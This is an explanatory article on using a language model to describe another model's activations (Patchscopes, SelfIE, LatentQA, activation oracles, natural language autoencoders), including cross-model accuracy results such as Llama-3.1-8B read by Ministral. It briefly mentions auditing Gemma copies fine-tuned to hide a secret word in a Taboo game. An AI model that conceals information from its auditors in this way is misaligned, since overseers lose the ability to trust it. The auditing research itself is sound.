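# Reading a language model's activations with the same model, a fine-tuned copy or a different model: measured accuracy

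## What does it mean for one language model to read another's activations?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. For each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in the output. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers represent, but their older tools extract only narrow kinds of information. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is positive. The logit lens converts an activation into a guess at the next word. Since about 2024, several groups have used a language model to interpret activations. They insert an activation into the model's computation, add a question or instruction in plain English, and treat the resulting text as a description of the information in the activation.

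Reading an activation here means only taking it in and writing a description of it. The model that does this is the decoder, and the model being studied is the subject model. The decoder can be the subject model itself, a closely related model, or a model from another company. Whether and why the choice of decoder affects accuracy depends on how models store information.

### Activations and the residual stream

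A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of layer ℓ as

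h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the vector once attention has made its addition but before the MLP has. This running total is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream holds whatever the model has computed so far about that stretch of text.

An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It usually contains far more information than the identity of its token. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) decoded a model's activations for the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer. The early descriptions were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after several layers.

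Particular directions in this space often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers search for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li et al., 2026) used dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B with about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of values in an activation.

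### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers pretrain a model by starting from random weights and adjusting them over an enormous body of text. They can then fine-tune it by adjusting those weights further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant or to teach a model to answer questions about activations.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires fewer resources. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA instead of W. The matrices B and A are small because their shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly, which is useful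 when one needs both the subject and a modified copy of it.

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights and usually stays fairly close to them, so there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to change how it stores information. A separately pretrained model starts from different random weights and doesn't inherit the original model's way of storing information.

### The three arrangements

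In same-model decoding, the decoder is the subject model, either unchanged or fine-tuned only to read activations. Patchscopes, in its basic form, needs no training. The researcher inserts an activation into the same model's run on a different prompt and looks at what the model writes next. SelfIE is a closely related method that also needs no training. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the subject model on activations paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends that training to a wider mixture of tasks. In natural language autoencoders, which are also trained, one model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from the text.

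A model's fine-tuned relative shares its pretrained ancestor and differs from it by further training. Relatives come up mostly in auditing, where someone has fine-tuned a model and an investigator wants to find out what changed. One test uses copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each copy gives hints toward a secret word and never states it. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle only on the original Gemma model's activations, then applied it to the Taboo copies without retraining it.

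In cross-model decoding, the decoder and the subject were pretrained separately. Belinda Li et al. include two versions. In the first, Llama-3.1-70B reads Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to the same series but differs in size and started from different weights. In the second, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reads Llama-3.1-8B, so the pairing is also cross-family.

Every trained "same-model" decoder is a fine-tuned copy of the subject, so its weights differ from the subject's. Karvonen and colleagues collect activations from the model without its LoRA adapter and feed them to the model with the adapter on. Belinda Li et al. acknowledge in a footnote that their setup is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, since they hold the subject fixed and train only the decoder. Only untrained methods have the unchanged subject read its own activations. For trained decoders, comparing "own" with "different" therefore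 means comparing two starting points. Both models get the same training on the subject's activations, but one began as a copy of the subject.

The term "target model" is confusing because the Patchscopes paper uses it for the decoder, the model that reads the activations, while most later work uses it for the subject, the model whose activations are read.

| Work | Name for the subject model | Name for the decoder |
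|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | source model | target model |
| Pan and colleagues | target LLM | decoder |
| Karvonen and colleagues | target model | Activation Oracle |
| Belinda Li et al. | target model | explainer model |

The meaning of "target prompt" reverses in the same way. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for the text surrounding the inserted activation in the decoder, while Karvonen and colleagues use it for the text the subject was processing when they recorded the activation.

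### Why separately trained models need not share coordinates

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, where the first represents how positive a film review is and the second how formal it is. If we rotate every activation 90 degrees anticlockwise, (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Review | Original activation | After rotation | What a decoder for the old axes would report |
|---|---|---|---|
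| Very positive, slightly casual | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | Slightly positive, very formal |
| Negative, formal | (−2, 2) | (−2, −2) | Negative, casual |

The rotation loses no information. Both vectors keep their lengths and the angle between them, and anyone who knows about the rotation can recover sentiment and formality exactly. But a decoder that reads the first number as sentiment and the second as formality will still get the reviews wrong, and its wrong answers will be as fluent as right ones. A linear map fixes this. Here it is the matrix that rotates vectors 90 degrees clockwise, sending (x, y) to (y, −x), so (1, 3) becomes (3, −1) again.

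A representation space is the coordinate system in which a model's activations have meaning. The example shows two such spaces with identical content and different axes, and the same is possible in real models. A model's components read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting each matrix to compensate gives a model with new coordinates and the same behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 numbers per activation. They first replaced its normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike, then multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's prediction error changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

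The freedom is not quite complete in practice. In large models, certain coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other, which would be very unlikely if training treated all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes this because it scales its updates separately for each coordinate. But even if training favors the axes, two runs can still place the same concept on different ones.

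Separately trained networks can represent the same data in different coordinates, which is easier to see in small networks. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a network several times from scratch on the same images of handwritten digits. The network compresses each image to two numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The runs produced nearly the same cloud of points at different orientations. The compressing half of one network therefore can't be paired with the rebuilding half of another, which was trained on points in a different orientation. The same paper compares two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the researchers instead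 described each word by its similarity to 300 reference words within its own set, the average rose to 0.86. The relations among words were largely the same in both sets, even though the raw coordinates had almost nothing in common.

Separately trained models can also differ in how many numbers their activation vectors contain. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers that encode the same Persian cat, one with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048. An activation from the first has to be converted before it fits into the second.

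An alignment map is a linear function, or an affine one (linear plus a constant shift), that converts vectors from one model's space into another's. To find one, researchers run both models on the same texts, record the matching activations, and choose the matrix Π that minimizes the average distance between h_decoder and Π·h_subject. The matrix can be rectangular, so the two models' vectors can have different lengths. In work on smaller networks, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, used such maps to connect the front half of one network to the already trained back half of another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of language models and used them to transfer SAE features.

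The easiest case is when two models' activations differ only by a rotation. Two language models of different sizes, trained on different data, may represent different distinctions, and no linear map can restore a distinction that the subject model never represented. Researchers disagree about how far separately trained models converge on the same internal structure. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker claim that models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns. They find less support for the stronger claim that the representations themselves approach a common form, and note that recent studies have found the similarity measures used to support it fragile.

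### What depends on the choice of decoder

A decoder that starts from the same base model as its subject is limited to that model and its fine-tuned versions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained separate oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Training took modest compute, with ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the Qwen oracle and 90 hours on the newer H200 for the Llama one, but it must be repeated for every new base model. A decoder for a small model is also small itself, which limits what it knows and how well it can express what it reads.

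A separate decoder could be stronger than its subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed using a stronger decoder when the subject is not expressive enough to answer a question about its own activations. One decoder might also serve many subjects, with an alignment map for each, so an auditor would not have to train a new decoder whenever a developer released a model.

The opposing view is what Belinda Li et al. call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. If this advantage comes only from shared coordinates, a good alignment map should remove most of a different model's disadvantage as a decoder. The map would not remove an advantage that came from shared knowledge. Ghandeharioun et al. point out that the decoder's computation after the insertion can add information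 that the activation did not contain. A copy of the subject has roughly the same knowledge as the subject, so it may fill gaps with the same facts and the same mistakes.

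## How do the decoders take in an activation, and where do they rely on a shared space?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has connected the United States with the dollar by the time it has read the country's name. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li et al., 2025) tests decoders on facts of this kind, written as triples such as (United States, currency, dollar). The researcher runs the subject model on a sentence containing the name and records the activation for the token "States" at a middle layer. Researchers usually choose the last token of a name because attention in these models reaches only backwards, so "States" can take in information from "United" but not the reverse. The decoder then has to produce the word "dollar" from that activation.

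### Inserting a vector into an untrained model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues use "source run" to mean the subject model's ordinary run on the sentence. The sentence, the token position i, the subject model and the layer ℓ together specify one activation, h_i^ℓ. Five more settings determine how the decoder receives it.

| Setting | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the decoder | T | "The currency of x" |
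| Position of the placeholder | i* | The last token, "x" |
| Mapping function | f | The identity, which leaves the vector unchanged |
| Decoder | M* | The subject model itself |
| Insertion layer | ℓ* | Layer 5 |

The decoder processes "The currency of x" normally up to layer ℓ*. There the researcher overwrites its activation for "x":

h̄_{i*}^{ℓ*} ← f(h_i^ℓ)

The bar marks an activation in the decoder's run. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and the decoder continues the text. If the vector holds enough information about the United States, and the later layers process it as they would the decoder's own vector for a country, the continuation should contain "dollar". Ghandeharioun and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and accepted the answer if it appeared anywhere among them. They also tried every insertion layer and counted a success at any of them, which is generous.

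The decoder never receives the original sentence. If it is decoding the activation for "States" in "She paid in dollars all across the United States", it has no access to the word "dollars", although the subject's attention may already have copied some information about that word into the activation.

The replacement happens at only one layer, so earlier layers still hold activations for the letter "x", and later tokens can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When they decoded "Paris Hilton" with Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, the descriptions identified the right person by layer 6. From layer 7 onwards, where they also inserted the vector at a later layer, the model began to write definitions of a variable or placeholder. Inserting the vector early avoids most of this contamination, but it often puts a middle-layer vector where the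 decoder would normally hold an early-layer one.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the same replacement and asks the model to describe the vector. Its standard prompt puts five placeholders in the user's message and begins the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". All five receive the same activation at layer 3 of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. For "States", the reply might describe the country without mentioning money, so a researcher interested in currency would have to ask a narrower question. One of the paper's tests narrows the request by asking the model to choose between two possible states of an object. Inserting the activation before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later. Chen, Vondrick and Mao suspect that a late insertion leaves too few layers for the information to reach the token where the model writes its answer.

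A decoder can also add facts of its own, for instance by following "the United States" with "whose currency is the dollar". Chen, Vondrick and Mao therefore give each word a relevancy score, which is the word's probability with the vector inserted minus its probability without it:

P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Both terms include the same earlier words. In this example, "dollar" would probably score close to zero, because "the United States" already makes it likely. The low score would mean only that the decoder could write the word from the earlier words without the activation, which might still contain information about the dollar.

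SelfIE is also sensitive to the scale of the inserted vector. Belinda Li et al. used it as a baseline for describing SAE features. They inserted each feature vector v at five scales (v, 5v, 10v, 25v and 50v) and kept the best description, so they treat the resulting score as an upper bound on SelfIE's performance.

The structure of the residual stream suggests why the inserted vector's length matters. Each module normalises its input, so its output has roughly the same size whether the incoming vector is long or short. The module then adds this output to the unnormalised vector. An update of length 1 is as long as an inserted vector of length 1, but only 2 per cent as long as one of length 50. The decoder therefore barely changes a very long vector, while the first layers' updates outweigh a very short one.

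### Training the decoder on activations

An inserted vector is unlike the vectors that a model without this fine-tuning normally processes at that point in its computation. Barez and colleagues identify this as the problem that LatentQA's fine-tuning addresses. The training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), uses examples that each consist of activations, a question and an answer.

Pan and colleagues create them by writing prompts in two parts: a control, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a stimulus, such as an ordinary user message. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the control. The subject model processes both parts, but in the basic design the decoder receives only the activations from the stimulus. A version of the running example might have the control "Answer as a shopkeeper in the United States", the stimulus "How much is a coffee?" and the question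 "Which currency will the assistant use?" The decoder doesn't receive the activations of the tokens that name the country, so it has to use whatever information the subject model's attention has carried from the control into the stimulus.

Training adjusts the decoder to reduce

−log p(answer | h^ℓ, question)

averaged over the examples. Here h^ℓ is the whole row of activations from layer ℓ, with one vector per token, where Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation of a single token. A LIT decoder therefore usually receives much more information than a Patchscope does, whichever model does the reading. In the standard setup, the activations come from layer 15 of the subject and enter the decoder at its first layer. Because the decoder meets this mismatch in every training example, its weights can adapt to it.

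Karvonen and colleagues keep this question-and-answer format for activation oracles but change how the vectors enter. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then one question mark per activation, then the question. For the two tokens of the country's name, it could be "Layer 18: ? ? What currency does this country use?" After the oracle's second layer, each question mark's activation h changes to

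h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the subject's activation and ‖·‖ denotes a vector's length. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the activation already there. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 and adds it. An SAE feature of length 1 would grow to length 10. The oracle therefore doesn't need SelfIE's search over scales, although it loses any information that the subject had stored in the length of v. The vector is added to the placeholder's activation because direct replacement, as in LIT, made activations grow excessively during the oracle's training.

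This norm matching also removes one difference between models, since activations in one may be much longer than in another. It doesn't change a vector's direction, so a vector from a rotated representation space still points the wrong way.

Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about system prompts.** These come from the LatentQA data. Some examples use activations from the system prompt itself, and others use the user's message alone or with the model's reply.
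- **Classification.** The researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, for instance about whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives between 1 and 20 consecutive activations from a text and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that come before or after them. Given the activations for "United States" in "The Treasury of the United States prints dollar bills", it might have to produce "prints dollar bills". The input and output tokens never overlap, and any text can supply examples without human labels.

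The training activations come from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the subject's layers (layers 9, 18 and 27 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B), and the main tests use those from the middle. The layer number in the prompt would need care if the same oracle read a different model, because layer 18 is halfway through Qwen3-8B but less than a quarter of the way through Llama-3.3-70B.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

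LIT and activation oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. In a natural language autoencoder, a verbalizer writes a description of the activation and a reconstructor turns that description back into a vector, which tests whether the description contains enough information to recover the activation. The verbalizer takes no question, so the researcher in the currency example would have to look for a mention of the dollar in whatever it wrote about "States".

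The verbalizer starts with a fixed prompt that contains a placeholder. The researchers scale the activation to a constant length and replace the placeholder's embedding with it before the first layer. The verbalizer then writes a description.

The reconstructor receives only that description, inside another fixed prompt. It has the subject's architecture but stops at layer ℓ, the layer that supplied the original activation. It then applies an affine map to its own layer-ℓ activation for the last token. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a copy of the subject needs this map because the two models' activations lie in different regions of the same space. The reconstructor has processed a prompt containing a description, while the subject was partway through some other text.

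The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, h̄ is the mean activation over the data, and E denotes an average. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean.

Both parts begin as copies of the subject model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to train these copies directly, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given a deeper layer's activation in place of a word's starting vector. They therefore gave both parts a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised many passages, each cut off at a random token. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from that token's activation, and the reconstructor learned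 to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that give a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

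FVE measures how well the pair recovers vectors, not whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbalizer always wrote "euro" for American contexts, and the reconstructor had learned this usage, the reconstructor could recover the vector as well from "euro" as from "dollar". The style penalty wouldn't prevent this error, because it discourages codes that people can't read and "euro" is an ordinary word.

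Newer versions take in more than one activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) first train a standard version on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Their improved verbalizer receives the current token's activations from layers 8 to 35, plus a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still has to recover only the layer 24 activation.

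An autoencoder built from a different model would have to translate between representation spaces twice. The verbalizer would have to take in the subject's vectors, and the reconstructor would have to produce vectors in the subject's space. The reconstructor's affine map could do the second translation. When the reconstructor is a copy of the subject, this map only has to correct for the difference between the two prompts, but with a separately pretrained model it would also have to translate between the two models' spaces.

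### Why the identity map needs matching coordinates

Suppose the decoder is a rotated copy of the subject, like the one that Elhage and colleagues built. If R is the rotation and the subject's activation for "States" is h, the decoder's own activation for that token is Rh. Wherever the subject reads from the stream with a matrix W, the decoder uses WR⁻¹, where R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, so both get the same result:

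WR⁻¹(Rh) = Wh

With the identity map, the decoder receives the subject's vector h where it would normally have Rh, and it computes WR⁻¹h. The subject would have computed this from R⁻¹h, which may represent another country or nothing recognisable. Choosing f(h) = Rh removes the error. The identity works only if R⁻¹h is close to h in the directions that the later layers use. In an untrained method the decoder's weights are fixed too, so nothing else can correct the error.

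When the decoder is the subject model and the vector is inserted at the layer it came from, the coordinates match by construction. When the vector is inserted at another layer, decoding depends on how far the model's layers share a space. Chen, Vondrick and Mao hypothesise that they do, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and their untrained method can extract information from later layers' activations inserted at layer 3. The verbalizer produced nonsense before its warm start, which is evidence that the layers don't share a space completely. The two experiments used different models, prompts and scales, so they don't directly contradict each other, and both are compatible with layers that share their coordinates only in part.

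The tuned lens, an earlier tool that Ghandeharioun and colleagues include in their framework, accounts for such differences by using an affine map to carry activations from one layer to the last layer of the same model. A vector's location within a layer may also matter. In early experiments, Belinda Li et al. trained decoders on features from parts of the subject other than the residual stream, and the decoders described these features poorly. Li et al. suspect that a vector has to enter the decoder at the same type of location it came from. Their decoders receive vectors at the embedding layer, where the residual stream begins.

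Trained decoders can tolerate a mismatch because training adjusts their weights. Millicent Li et al. trained Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct as a LIT decoder directly on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without fitting a separate map. This is possible because both models use vectors of 4,096 numbers. The decoder then has to learn the subject's coordinates as well as how to answer questions about the activations. A copy of the subject needs to learn much less about the coordinates.

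### Affine maps and trained projections

SelfIE has no step for converting an activation from Llama-3.1-8B into the 8,192 numbers that Llama-3.1-70B needs, since its designers meant it for a model that reads itself. In Patchscopes, the mapping function f can be an affine alignment map:

f(h) = Ah + b

The matrix A has one row for each number in the decoder's vectors and one column for each number in the subject's. The constant vector b accounts for the difference between the two models' average activations.

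Researchers fit the map by least squares, which means choosing the A and b that minimise

Σ_s ‖A h_s + b − h*_s‖²

where h_s and h*_s are the two models' activations for text s. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used 10,000 text samples for such fits. In their experiments with Vicuna 7B as the subject and Vicuna 13B as the decoder, A is a matrix of 5,120 by 4,096, or about 21 million entries. That sounds like too many to learn from 10,000 samples, but each output number depends on only 4,096 weights and one constant, and every sample supplies an equation for it. Cross-family pairs bring a further complication, because the two models may divide the same text into different tokens, and researchers then have to decide which positions correspond.

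The layers have to correspond too. Vicuna 7B has 32 layers and Vicuna 13B has 40, and layer 16 of one may not have the same function as layer 16 or layer 20 of the other. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared many pairs of layers and found that insertion tended to work best between corresponding points in the two models, or into the larger model's early layers.

Even the best-fitting map can't add a distinction that the subject's vectors lack. If the decoder's vectors separate American dollars from Canadian dollars and the subject's don't, the map will send both currencies to roughly the average of the decoder's two vectors, and the decoder may name either one equally fluently.

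Belinda Li et al. take a different approach and train the map together with the decoder. The subject's vector v from layer ℓ enters as Π_ℓ v, where Π_ℓ is a matrix called a linear projection, with a separate one for every layer of the subject. Training minimises

−log p(description | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

so the projection improves whenever a change makes the correct description more likely. It doesn't have to reproduce the decoder's own activations. The decoder's weights change at the same time, and the two can settle on any arrangement that gives good descriptions. Success with a least-squares map and an untouched decoder is evidence that the two spaces are close to linearly related. Success with a trained projection is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have learned to work with unfamiliar coordinates.

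The projection's starting values also matter. Belinda Li et al. started from random matrices for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. For the 70B model, they also tried projections first fitted to bring the subject's activations close to the decoder's, much like the least-squares map but without the constant b. Full fine-tuning could change every entry of Qwen's projections. They trained the 70B model's projections and other weights with LoRA, which could add only a low-rank correction to each starting matrix. A random 8,192 by 4,096 projection therefore stayed largely random, which limited how closely the 70B decoder could match the subject's coordinates.

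## How did Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA decoders do on another model's activations?

Of the three papers that introduced these methods, only the Patchscopes paper tested a decoder on a different model's activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked whether a larger model could describe a smaller model's activations better than the smaller model itself could. They weren't sure that inserting one model's activations into another would produce anything sensible, since two models can differ in architecture and training.

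### Patchscopes within one model family

Patchscopes used a larger model to read a smaller model's activations in two pairs, Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B and Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B. An affine map carried each activation from the smaller model into the larger one.

In the first test, the decoder had to recover the most likely next token in the original prediction. Its prompt paired tokens with themselves, like "lamp→lamp; seven→seven", and ended with the inserted vector, to encourage the decoder to write out the token the vector represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 texts they had not used for fitting. They measured precision, the fraction of texts on which the decoder's most likely token matched the original prediction's. Precision reached about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia, but these are the best results among many pairs of layers, so a typical pair did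 worse.

An affine map can evidently carry a good deal of information between two models of the same family, but it's less clear how much of that information is specific to the subject model. Two models trained on similar text often predict the same next token, and the map was trained to approximate the decoder's own activation for each text. A correct answer shows that the map preserved information about the text, but the decoder might have made the same prediction if it had processed the text itself.

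The second test used descriptions of people, places and things. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, and ran the subject model on each name. The decoder's prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, followed by a placeholder for the activation. They tried activations from the first ten layers and compared the decoder's text with a short description from Wikipedia.

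Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly used RougeL, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If Wikipedia has "Country in the Middle East" and the decoder writes "Country in the United Kingdom", they share "Country in the". That is three of the five words in each text, so the decoder scores 0.6 despite describing the wrong place. A second measure, based on sentence meaning, showed similar trends, so the trends don't depend only on shared phrasing.

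Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and rare entities. The larger model has to work with converted activations, which should hurt its descriptions, but it also knows more and writes better. If both decoders can identify Diana, Princess of Wales, from an activation, the larger one may write a fuller description of her from its own knowledge. That would raise its score because the reference text comes from Wikipedia, not from anything known about Vicuna 7B. The result shows that the larger decoder's advantages usually outweighed any loss from conversion, but not how large that loss was.

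The Pythia pair was an exception. Pythia 6.9B described its own activations better than Pythia 12B described its own, and using the larger model as the decoder helped less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model may favour producing output over identifying what its input refers to. A poor alignment map is a less likely explanation, because the Pythia pair had the higher precision in the next-token test.

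These conditions also favoured conversion. Both Vicuna models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's first Llama models, and both Pythia models were trained on the same text. The two models in each pair split text into the same tokens, so their token positions line up. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left pairs from different families to future work.

### Why the SelfIE and LatentQA papers don't settle the question

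Chen, Vondrick and Mao always inserted activations into a second run of the same model, so the SelfIE paper has no cross-model result. However, its comparison of model sizes helps in interpreting the Vicuna experiment. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-Chat each read their own activations from descriptions of a text-based game and chose which of two states an object was in. The two smaller models were less accurate than the 70B model.

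Much of that difference came from how well the models followed the instruction. About 27 per cent of the 7B model's replies and 18 per cent of the 13B model's gave neither of the two options, compared with 4 per cent of the 70B model's. When Chen, Vondrick and Mao left those replies out, all three models had similar accuracy. A larger decoder can thus appear to extract more from an activation when it's only better at answering in the required form. Something similar may have helped Vicuna 13B, although its prompt used examples instead of an instruction.

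The LatentQA paper has no cross-model result either, because Pan and colleagues always started the decoder as a copy of the subject, in experiments with both Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Their results do show how much training matters when the model stays the same. On questions about facts such as an athlete's sport, their trained decoder was on average 38 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods of this kind. In another test, the subject had a hidden instruction to impersonate a famous person, and the decoder had to identify the person from the activations for the user's messages. It beat SelfIE by about 76 points or more on both an easy and a hard set of people. A fair comparison of same-model and different-model decoders therefore has to train both adequately.

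### Llama-3.1-8B read by Ministral-8B

Millicent Li et al. ran what they believe was the first test of these methods across model families. They decoded activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either Llama itself or Ministral-8B-Instruct. For LIT, they trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations, using the LatentQA data. For Patchscopes, they left Ministral unchanged and fitted an affine map on part of the same data.

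The test covered six kinds of factual relation. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. The table gives the fraction correct, and its last row averages the relations with equal weight.

| Relation | Examples | LIT, Llama decoder | LIT, Ministral decoder | Patchscopes, Llama decoder | Patchscopes, Ministral decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
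| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Athlete and position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Athlete and sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

With LIT, changing the decoder from Llama to Ministral cut the average score from 0.64 to 0.08, with a large fall on every relation. Weighting each relation by its number of examples gives a similar drop, from 0.71 to 0.09. Even 0.09 may overstate how much Ministral extracted, because its best score, 0.20, was on athletes' sports, where a decoder that always named the same popular sport could also be right fairly often.

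Some of Ministral's answers about Llama's activations had little to do with the text Llama had processed. For a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. For a passage about a battalion in Vietnam, it wrote that a new species of butterfly came from Australia. Millicent Li et al. chose these examples because they were failures, but add that most of the outputs were far from the right answer. The sentences were still fluent, so a user who didn't know the answer would have had no sign that they were wrong.

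The Patchscopes results are less clear. The average fell only from 0.12 to 0.08, and Ministral did better than Llama on two relations and equally well on a third. Both decoders were wrong most of the time, so changing the model could not have lowered accuracy by much.

### Was Ministral simply a weak decoder?

Neither a general weakness at reading activations nor missing knowledge explains the fall to 0.08. Millicent Li et al. also trained a Ministral decoder on Ministral's own activations, and with LIT it averaged 0.61 on the same six relations, almost as good as Llama on its own activations. Ministral averaged 0.68 when it received the original text instead of activations, so it didn't lack the relevant facts either.

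In the main comparison, however, the scores for Llama reading Llama with LIT are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15, while the scores for Ministral reading Llama come from layer 15 alone. Millicent Li et al. report results for layer 15 elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison can use the same layer throughout.

| Subject | Decoder | LIT average, layer 15 | Patchscopes average, layer 15 |
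|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.61 | 0.10 or 0.12 |
| Ministral | Ministral | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Llama | Ministral | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For LIT, the correction makes almost no difference. Llama's average on its own activations drops from 0.64 to 0.61, mostly because its score on foods falls from 0.45 to 0.30. That is a difference of about five answers, since there are only 36 foods. Ministral's average on its own activations rises to 0.63. Both same-model decoders still score about eight times as high as the cross-family one.

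For Patchscopes, the correction removes most of the apparent loss. Ministral scored about the same on Llama's activations as on its own. It scored 0.00 on foods in both cases, so the 0.00 in the main table isn't evidence of a cross-model failure. The scores are too low to show that the affine map solved the problem of different coordinates, because an untrained decoder that extracts almost nothing from its own activations can't lose much when it reads another model's.

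### How far the scoring rules move the Patchscopes results

The table has two values for Llama reading its own activations with Patchscopes because Millicent Li et al. report two sets of scores for what appears to be the same setup, with activations from layer 15 inserted at the decoder's first layer. One set averages 0.12 and the other 0.10. The gap between Llama and Ministral as decoders is about 0.04 or about 0.01, depending on the set used.

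The number of attempts the decoder gets makes a much larger difference. The usual Patchscopes rule counts a success at any insertion layer, so Llama, with 32 layers, gets 32 attempts. Under this rule, Llama's score on its own activations, averaged over layers 1 to 15, was 0.38 instead of about 0.1.

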